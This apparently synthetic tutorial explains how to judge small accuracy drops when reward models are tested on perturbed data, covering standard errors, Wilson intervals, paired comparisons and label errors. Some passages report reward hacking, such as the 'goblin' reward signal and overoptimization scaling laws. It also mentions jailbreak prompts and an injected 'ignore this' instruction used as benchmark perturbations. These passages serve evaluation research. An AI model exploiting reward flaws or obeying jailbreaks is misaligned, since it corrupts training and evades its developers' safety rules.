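# Judging Small Accuracy Changes When Reward Models Are Tested on Perturbed Data

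## Reward models, accuracy and sampling error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train and grade chatbots. Because the scores affect training, researchers test whether reward models stay accurate when a test item is changed in a way that should not matter, such as rewording the question or adding a typo. They measure accuracy as how often the model gives the better of two responses the higher score, and report how much it falls after the change. Often it falls by only a few percentage points on a few hundred items, and a difference that small can come from luck in which items the test contains.

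Reward models are one kind of preference model, which is any learned model that picks the better of two responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Researchers can still calculate an implicit reward for a response by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the same model before training. A language model can also serve as a judge if the researcher puts the prompt and both responses into a template. One way to get the model's pick is to compare the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", as *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a robustness benchmark, does.

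### From a score gap to a probability

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a part that outputs a single number. The training data are preference pairs: a prompt, a "chosen" response that carries the label "better", and a "rejected" response that carries the label "worse". A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels. If the chosen response scores $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$, then

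$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}}$$

The difference $s_c - s_r$ is the score gap. A gap of −1 gives a probability of 27%, 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

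The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The unit is also arbitrary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the gap by a noise scale β, so a gap of 2 gives a probability of 88% when β is 1 but 73% when β is 2. Anyone comparing gaps from two reward models has to put them on a common scale first.

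The formula is also an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. It supposes that one number per response explains every choice, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cautions that real preferences may not have that structure. (If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce it.)

In *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for reward models, each item is a preference pair. The model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right. This is a crude measure because it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 8. A model that guesses gets about 50%.

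### Why small errors matter

The standard use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as the target of the optimization, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the language model learns to produce more of that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

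Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it unfolds. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimized language models against the small ones. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's own score kept climbing. For the simplest method, best-of-$n$ (sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest score), the gold reward followed

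$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the noise scale above. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance.

More training data delays the problem, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the allowed divergence. When data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons increases the achievable gain by only about 41%.

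After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, that signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but use of the words spread to answers produced without that setting.

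Ordinary benchmark accuracy can miss such errors. The best reward models score 95% or more on RewardBench, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these scores partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark. They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. When it was used to select or train for better responses, it won up to 59% of comparisons against a conventionally trained model, which is some evidence that robustness helps outside the test.

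### Perturbations and drops

Suppose a prompt reads "Which planet is nearest the sun?", the chosen response is "Mercury." and the rejected response is "Venus." A reward model scores them 2.3 and 0.9. The gap is 1.4, so the model gets the item right. Now someone rewrites the prompt as "what planet is closest to the sun" without changing either response. Mercury is still the correct answer, but the scores are now 1.1 and 1.5. The gap is −0.4, so the model gets the item wrong.

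A perturbation alters the prompt or the responses in a way that should leave the correct preference unchanged, though designing one that does so takes some care. The drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the perturbed ones, in percentage points, so it is negative if accuracy rises. If a model gets 45 of 50 items right before the perturbation and 43 after it, accuracy falls from 90% to 86% and the drop is 4 points.

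### A test set is a sample

Those 50 items matter only as a sample of the questions the test's makers could have asked. A different 50 would have given a somewhat different accuracy for the same model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by treating the items as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The model has some true accuracy $p$ over that population. Its accuracy on the test set is an estimate of $p$, and the difference between the two is the sampling error.

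The typical size of the miss follows from a short calculation. Give each item 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. A single item then has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent items has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the square root of that is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since $p$ is unknown, the analyst plugs in the observed accuracy. For a model at 90%:

| Items | Standard error (points) | 1.96 standard errors (points) |
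|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The error also depends on the model's accuracy, and with 400 items it is 2.5 points for a model at 50% and under 0.9 points for a model at 97%.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the randomness comes entirely from the choice of items. (A language model that samples its verdicts adds further noise.) *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the particular items in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader universe of similar items. A reward model with fixed scores that gets 360 of 400 items right has a benchmark accuracy of 90%, with no sampling error. There is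 uncertainty only when a claim extends to items outside the set, as claims about robustness nearly always do. NIST notes that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The super-population is hypothetical, because RewardBench combines pairs from existing datasets with pairs curated by its makers and is not a random sample of any real population. The standard error therefore covers only random sampling variation. No formula based on $n$ can detect whether the items differ systematically from what users ask. The formula also assumes that items are independent, which is false when several share a prompt.

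Miller recommends reporting the number of items and the standard error next to every accuracy. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed accuracy to 1.96 above, so a model with 360 of 400 items right has an interval of 87.1% to 92.9%. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew a fresh test set and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy, provided the assumptions held. Statisticians call that percentage the coverage.

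On small test sets this simple interval is a bit too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test sets from models whose true accuracy they knew, and with 100 items the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The method also breaks outright at the edges. A model with every item right has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

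$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 90 of 100 items right, the simple interval is 84.1% to 95.9% and the Wilson interval is 82.6% to 94.5%. With 100 of 100 right, the Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%, which is more sensible than the simple interval's single point at 100%.

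### P-values and how people misread them

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what a hypothesis predicts as the one observed, if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. The hypothesis is usually that there is no effect (the null hypothesis). For example, suppose a preference model gets 60 of 100 items right. If it were guessing, its expected accuracy would be 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so 60% is two standard errors above that. The p-value is the probability that a guesser's accuracy would be at least that far from 50% in either direction, which is about 0.046 by the normal approximation or 0.057 by an exact count.

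The significance level is a cut-off, conventionally 0.05, that the researcher sets before seeing the data. Researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is at or below the cut-off. In the guessing example, the two calculations give p-values on opposite sides of the cut-off, though they describe the same 60 items and almost the same strength of evidence, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the word "significant".

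Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 misreadings. The most tempting is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.04 for a drop in accuracy does not mean a 96% chance that the perturbation did harm, because the calculation assumes that it did none. A p-value of 0.40 does not show that the perturbation is harmless, since a small test set will often produce large p-values even when the true drop is serious. A significant drop is not necessarily a large one, because with enough items a drop of a tenth of a point can be significant. The 0.05 level is the rate of false alarms when there is no true drop, not the share of significant findings that are false.

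A small p-value can also mean that some other assumption failed. For example, the items may not have been independent, or the researcher may have tried twenty perturbations and reported only the one that changed accuracy most.

Even experts often misinterpret significant results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Confidence intervals help somewhat. Among Australian students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. But people also misread intervals, typically by assuming that a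 particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

Suppose a reward model gets 360 of 400 preference pairs right, but only 348 after a researcher perturbs all 400. Its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. The drop may hold across the whole population of items, or it may be due to chance in which pairs were sampled.

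## How the perturbed test sets are made and what studies report

A fall from 90% to 87% is hard to interpret unless you know how the researcher altered the 400 pairs. In one common design, the researcher applies a fixed alteration to every item of an existing benchmark and scores the model again. In another, the researcher writes each response in several styles and compares all the combinations. Researchers normally keep the original labels in both designs, so if an alteration makes a label wrong, a correct judgment by the model is counted as an error.

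### Altering every item of a benchmark

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench, which has 2,985 items. They ask only that the model prefer the same response before and after a transformation. Wrapping both responses in quotation marks, for example, should not change which one is better. They allow the scores themselves to change, because the quotation marks arguably make a response worse in style and might justify a lower score.

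Nine of the transformations are "controlled", which means a fixed template changes the text but not its meaning. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both responses. Others put spaces around punctuation, add a random Twitter handle or web address, or append strings such as "and true is true". The harsher ones copy the chosen response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, or encode the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet.

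Ten more are "naturalistic" and imitate the noise of real use. In one, a language model, Llama-3-70B, paraphrases the text. In another, translation software turns it into Spanish and back five times, and in a third, speech software reads it aloud and transcribes the result. The rest replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, introduce typos of several kinds, or delete a random word.

The last nine transformations each target one kind of item. Four alter Python code, for example by adding comments or shortening variable names. Four put a request that a model should refuse inside a "jailbreak" prompt, a text designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The remaining one swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics items. In the original items, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected response always puts it under the heading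 "# Answer", so a model could get every item right from the format alone.

Automatic rewriting can accidentally change a text's meaning. Wu and colleagues checked for this in back-translation, transcription and word deletion by comparing the original and rewritten texts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the two vectors point the same way), tried up to ten times per item, and dropped the item if no attempt passed. They also inspected transformed items by hand but report no figures.

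The drop is micro-averaged, so every item counts equally. RewardBench itself uses a more complicated average, so the accuracies do not match its leaderboard. Each transformation covers only the items to which it applies, so recalculating a drop requires the starting accuracy on those same items. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, starts at 79.2% on all items but at 84.8% when the code items are left out.

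### From no change to a collapse

Wu and colleagues tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard of December 2024. Seven were reward models and three were language models that act as judges, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. (The published version of the paper adds GPT-4o.) Their accuracies for the ten models give these drops, in percentage points, for nine of the transformations:

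| Transformation | Smallest drop | Median drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | −3.6 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| One word deleted | −0.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| "And true is true" | −12.9 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Keyboard typos | −6.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| Swapped answer format | −0.9 | 10.3 | 22.6 |
| Paraphrase | 7.9 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Lookalike letters | 19.8 | 32.1 | 39.0 |
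| "# bad" on chosen code, "# good" on rejected | 34.8 | 60.1 | 86.0 |

Swapping the answer format lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 95.3% to 72.7%. The misleading comments lowered the same model's accuracy on Python items from 92.7% to 22.0%, but its accuracy did not change when both responses carried the comment "# bad". Altering both responses in the same way can therefore fail to reveal a bias that appears when they are altered differently.

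An accuracy of 22% is clearly worse than guessing, even without a statistical test. Small changes are harder to judge, and accuracy moved by 3 points or less in about 30% of the 280 combinations of model and transformation. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered accuracy in all ten models, but never by more than 2.3 points.

Accuracy also rose surprisingly often. QRM-Llama3.1-8B did better under 15 of the 28 transformations, and strings such as "and true is true" raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 83.5%. It is hard to see how those strings could help in judging a response. The starting accuracy is oddly low for a model from the top of the leaderboard, so something in the setup may have depressed it. The rise is also a failure of robustness, because the model must have changed its preference on at least 12.9% of the items. In an average over models, this rise would offset other models' drops.

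Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual judgements change. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that judge recorded behaviour against a written instruction. Under one of its paraphrasing procedures, some models switched between "failure" and "success" on more than half of the recordings. It also found that some models with better average accuracy were less stable under paraphrase.

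The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues conclude that RewardBench may not rank models faithfully. That may be right, but on the full set of items this model led the next by only 0.3 points, or about nine items, so even a harmless transformation could easily have reversed the order.

The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, so "significantly" in the abstract's "significantly below-random accuracy" just means "far". The full table gives accuracy as a proportion rounded to two decimals, or the nearest percentage point, which produces entries such as 0.91 − 0.87 = 0.03. The charts give one more decimal, but neither the table nor the charts show whether a one-point drop is reliable.

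*Brittlebench* (2026), which perturbs the prompts of general language models, gives 95% intervals for its average drops. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Because this bootstrap redraws whole benchmarks, of which there are six, the intervals show how much the drop varies from one benchmark to another, not how much it depends on the choice of items.

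*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) deliberately searches for paraphrases that reverse a model's preference. It rewrites a pair for up to 15 rounds, guided by the model's own gradients, and reports how often the preference reverses. This tests whether a harmful paraphrase exists, whereas reWordBench measures the effect of an ordinary paraphrase, so a model can have a high reversal rate in the search and still show only a small accuracy drop on reWordBench.

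### Crossing three styles

If accuracy falls after a single change, the model may be generally confused, or it may favour some feature that the change added. In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these possibilities by writing every response in three styles.

The researchers began with one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and a jailbreak prompt then made it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, they paired a suitable answer with an unsuitable one. The unsuitable answer is a needless refusal if the prompt only sounds dangerous, and a harmful answer if the prompt is dangerous.

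GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and then summarize that to make a concise one. Three chosen and three rejected versions give nine pairings per prompt, which fall into three splits:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
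| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The better response has the richer style in the easy split, while the worse response has it in the hard split. Each split's accuracy is the average of its three cells. The normal split can serve as the baseline, although the test set has no original and perturbed versions in the sense of reWordBench.

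One example shows how a preference can depend on length. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", so it ranked the correct sentence higher by 0.01. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, scored 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal one and 46.6% on the hard one. Compared with the normal split, its accuracy was 14 points higher when style favoured the right answer and 28 points lower when style favoured the wrong one. A preference for long, formatted answers would produce this pattern, whereas mere confusion over style would lower accuracy in both cases. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 showed the opposite pattern, with 57.5% on the easy split and 69.4% on the hard one,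 and averaging over all nine pairings hides both models' biases.

The size of RM-Bench is a little uncertain. The number of chat items that survived the checks is given as 183 in the paper's text but 129 in its table, and the table's count would make 1,327 prompts in all. The nine pairings of a prompt share their content, so they are not independent items. *Reward Auditor* (2025) perturbs RM-Bench itself. On the 157 harmless prompts that only sound alarming, it reports accuracy changes in both directions, some as small as 0.006, which is one item.

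In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B that still showed style bias, scoring 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% on the three splits. Reweighting the training data to reduce the bias raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0 points. The standard error comes from five training runs with different random seeds, so it covers random variation in training but not in the choice of prompts.

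### Tests in which the preference should change

A reward model that ignored the prompt and scored only the responses would be useless, yet its accuracy would not drop at all when researchers altered the prompt. They therefore also need tests in which a small change of wording changes the right answer, so the model's scores should change too.

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) use pairs of similar prompts with different correct responses, which they call contrast instructions. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for and the other asks what ROM stands for. In the first test, the model scores both responses to one prompt and should give the matching response the higher score. In the second, it scores one response with each prompt and should give the matching prompt the higher score.

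Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, each trained on one of the four source datasets, got 53.6% on the first test and 49.4% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. People got about 82% on both, a rough estimate based on three of the paper's authors voting on 100 examples. A small drop in accuracy on perturbed data is reassuring only if the model also does well on tests like these.

Shen and colleagues found their prompts by looking for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, a range they chose because such prompts are worded alike but differ in meaning. The filter in reWordBench accepts anything above 0.7, so it may accept prompts whose meaning has changed. The two studies use different encoders, so their scores can't be compared directly. Even so, high similarity does not guarantee that the right answer has stayed the same.

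### When the label stops being right

The paper on reWordBench illustrates its transformations with the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean". The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected response lists three animals, sharks, whales and dolphins. Word deletion removes one of the prompt's nine words at random. In the published example it removes "live", and the chosen response is still better. If it removed "two", the rejected response would become a good answer too, and the similarity filter would probably not reject the changed prompt.

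A short calculation gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose that a model picks the truly better response on a share $p$ of the items, both before and after the perturbation, so the perturbation does it no harm at all. Suppose also that the perturbation makes a share $f$ of the labels wrong, and that the model is as accurate on those items as on the others. Where the label is still right, measured accuracy is $p$. Where it is wrong, the benchmark gives credit only if the model picks the worse response, which happens with probability $1-p$. Measured accuracy after the perturbation is therefore

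$$(1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = p - f(2p-1)$$

and the false drop is $f(2p-1)$. With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.03$ it is 2.4 points. The model that fell from 360 right out of 400 to 348 lost 12 items, and if 3% of the perturbed labels were wrong, they would account for about 10 of them.

| Labels made wrong | Model at 70% | Model at 90% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
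| 3% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |

A significance test cannot remove this error. It can establish that measured accuracy really fell, but the right-or-wrong counts cannot show whether the labels caused the drop. Adding items makes the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the false drop stays at 2.4 points, so the drop eventually becomes highly significant.

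The false drop is larger for more accurate models and zero for a model that guesses. It also depends on the model following the new meaning, so the benchmark lowers a model's score for handling the changed items correctly. A model that misses the change keeps its old choice, which still matches the old label, so its measured accuracy does not drop even though its true accuracy has fallen by $f(2p-1)$.

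Sometimes a perturbation makes the two responses equally good instead of reversing their order. If the model's choice then agrees with the label about half the time, the false drop is $f(p-\tfrac{1}{2})$, half as large as when the order reverses.

Labels that were wrong from the start lower measured accuracy both before and after the perturbation, at least for a model above 50%. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong throughout, and those items are otherwise typical, the measured drop is $(1-2e)$ times the true one. With 5% wrong, a true drop of 4 points is measured as 3.6. These errors shrink the drop slightly, whereas labels that become wrong through the perturbation can produce a measured drop even if the true drop is zero.

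RewardBench has at least some old errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces those it flagged in the main chat section to one labelling method. The benchmark's makers took responses from two language models with very different win rates, labelled the stronger model's response "chosen", and checked the ranking by hand. One flagged prompt asks for a description of reaching the summit of Everest, and according to the audit, the label favours a needless refusal.

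But such errors may be rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students judged each of 50 RewardBench items, drawn from those that ten leading models most often got wrong. Their majority vote matched the label for 98% of the items. With only 50 items, the Wilson interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%.

### How carefully studies check the perturbed labels

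Some perturbations hardly need a check. When Wu and colleagues append the rejected code to the chosen code, the addition comes after a return statement, so it never runs and the program still works. Paraphrases are riskier, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee equal meaning and rely on small-scale manual checks. Wrong labels probably don't explain all of a median drop of 11.7 points, because at 90% accuracy nearly 15% of the labels would have to be wrong, but they could explain a few points of it.

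For RM-Bench, too, Liu and colleagues describe checks only on the original responses, before GPT-4o rewrites them in other styles. In the chat section, the rejected responses average 489 tokens (words or pieces of words) with Markdown and 40 in the concise version. A summary that short could easily leave out the planted error, and then both the chosen and rejected responses would be correct.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) describe the most explicit checking procedure in *Reward Under Attack*, a study of process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. They had GPT-4o perturb solutions to mathematics problems in eight ways. Four were meant to preserve the meaning: rephrasing, adding words, removing words and reordering text within a step. The other four were meant to damage the reasoning or its link to the question, for example by attaching a solution to the wrong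 problem. GPT-4o then checked whether each meaning-preserving version had the same calculations, logic and conclusion as the original, and the researchers discarded those that failed. Finally, they inspected by hand the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the edits that preserve meaning, the average score changes were tiny:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
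|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork, so the models react to some real errors. The results for solutions attached to the wrong problem are less clear. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes them and Qwen largely misses them, but in the table Qwen's average score fell more, by 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Skywork.

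The manual check is useful but biased, because it selects items by their outcome. A faulty rewrite that moved the score by 0.6 is reviewed and may be removed, while an equally faulty one that moved it by 0.1 stays in the test set. This tends to make the models look more stable than they are. If the review removed 1% of the pairs, each with a change of −0.6, the average would rise by about 0.006, a large part of a reported change of −0.01. Another weakness is that GPT-4o both writes and checks the rewrites, so it may miss its own mistakes.

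These small changes are not directly comparable to the large paraphrase drops in reWordBench because the two studies measure different things. A score can change by 0.04 without reversing any preference, but the same change can reverse one if the two responses' scores were only 0.03 apart. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and filtering, and it is unclear how much of the discrepancy each difference explains.

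A fairer check is to draw perturbed items at random, regardless of how the model judged them, and have people relabel them without seeing the original label. The sample has to be fairly large. If people find no wrong labels in 100 random items, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the share of wrong labels is still 3.7%, so label errors could lower the measured accuracy of a model at 90% by about 3 points. With no wrong labels in 500 items, the upper limit falls to 0.8% and the possible false drop to about 0.6 points.

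## Why each item is compared with its own perturbed version

A perturbed benchmark contains each original item a second time, in altered form. An analyst can therefore check, item by item, whether the model was right before the perturbation and whether it was right afterwards. This sorts the $n$ items into four groups:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | $a$ | $b$ (losses) |
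| **Wrong before** | $c$ (gains) | $d$ |

Accuracy is $(a+b)/n$ before the perturbation and $(a+c)/n$ after it. The $a$ items that the model got right both times cancel in the subtraction:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

A fall from 360 right to 348 right out of 400 means that losses outnumber gains by 12, but it fixes neither number. Here are two models that both fall from 90% to 87%:

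| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 344 | 324 |
| Losses | 16 | 36 |
| Gains | 4 | 24 |
| Wrong both times | 36 | 16 |
| Drop | 3 points | 3 points |
| Flip rate | 5% | 15% |

Two accuracies alone can't distinguish these models. But the drop is much less certain for Model B.

### The paired standard error

Give each item a 1 if it is a loss, a −1 if it is a gain and a 0 if nothing changed. The average of these numbers is the drop. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every flip has a square of 1 and every other item has a square of 0, so the average square is $(b+c)/n$, the flip rate. Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the drop:

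$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For Model A, the standard error of the drop is $\sqrt{20 - 0.36}/400$, or 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. For Model B, it is $\sqrt{60 - 0.36}/400$, or 1.9 points, and the interval runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points. Model A's drop is probably real, but Model B's could easily be due to chance because its interval includes zero.

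The 0.36 has little effect in either case. When the drop is small, the standard error is close to the square root of the number of flips, divided by $n$, which is easy to calculate by hand.

The alternative is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. The two sampling variances then add up:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here $p_1$ is the accuracy before the perturbation and $p_2$ the accuracy after it. The formula gives 2.25 points for both models because it uses only the accuracies, and the interval is −1.4 to 7.4. This calculation would be correct if the researcher had scored the model on 400 original items and then perturbed 400 different ones.

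Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to show why it helps to compare scores on the same questions. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may have been easier. If both students took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

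Miller derives the paired formula for two models answering the same set of questions. The formula also applies to a perturbation if scores on the original items replace one model's scores and scores on the perturbed items replace the other's. Miller divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance, which changes the standard error by about a tenth of a percent with 400 items.

Accuracy barely enters the paired formula, which depends mainly on the flip rate. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, saw this in practice when comparing language models with compressed versions of themselves. The median flip rate was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14.0% on MMLU, a broader and easier exam. With equal numbers of questions, the standard error of a typical accuracy change would be about 1.7 times as large on MMLU.

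### Where the gain comes from

The two formulas differ by a covariance. Let $X$ be 1 if the model gets an item right before the perturbation and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the same for the perturbed version. Then

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The unpaired formula leaves out the last term. The covariance is $a/n - p_1p_2$, the share of items right both times minus the share to expect if the two results were unrelated. It can also be written as

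$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = p_1(1-p_1)\,(q_R - q_W)$$

where $q_R$ is the accuracy after the perturbation on items that the model first got right, and $q_W$ the accuracy on items that it first got wrong. For Model A these are 344 of 360 (96%) and 4 of 40 (10%), so the first result is an excellent guide to the second. For Model B they are 90% and 60%. The covariance is 0.077 for Model A and 0.027 for Model B. Subtracting it twice brings the variance per item down from 0.203 to 0.049 for Model A, and to 0.149 for Model B.

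The covariance arises because a pair of responses that is hard to tell apart is usually still hard to tell apart after a perturbation such as adding spaces around the commas. If the 400 items include unusually many easy ones, both accuracies come out too high, but most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the original and perturbed items came from separate test sets, each set would need about 1,650 items to match the precision for Model A.

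Pairing can also increase the standard error. A language model judge that always picks the first response has an accuracy of 50% if the chosen response comes first in half of the 400 items. Swapping the two responses in every item leaves accuracy at 50% but makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. The covariance is therefore negative, and the correct standard error is again the paired one, which is 5.0 points, rather than the 3.5 given by the unpaired formula.

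For accuracies of 90% and 87%, the two formulas give the same error if about 82 of the 400 items flip, which is the number expected if each item's two results were independent. With fewer flips, the paired error is smaller.

### How much pairing helps in real data

The closest measurements come from image recognition. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 image classifiers on clean images and on altered versions of the same images. They divided the paired variance by the unpaired one, so a lower ratio means a larger gain:

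| Alteration | Variance ratio for correctness |
|---|---|
| Digital corruption | 0.32 |
| Photograph of the image on a screen | 0.55 |
| Photograph of a printed copy | 0.87 |
| Printed copy, extreme conditions | 0.98 |

The corresponding ratios are 0.24 for Model A and 0.73 for Model B. Because the standard error depends on the square root of the ratio, pairing reduced it by about 40% under digital corruption but hardly at all in the extreme conditions. There, the classifiers got nearly every altered image wrong, which left little variation for the clean result to predict. Pairing therefore helps most with mild perturbations, which are also the ones likely to produce small drops.

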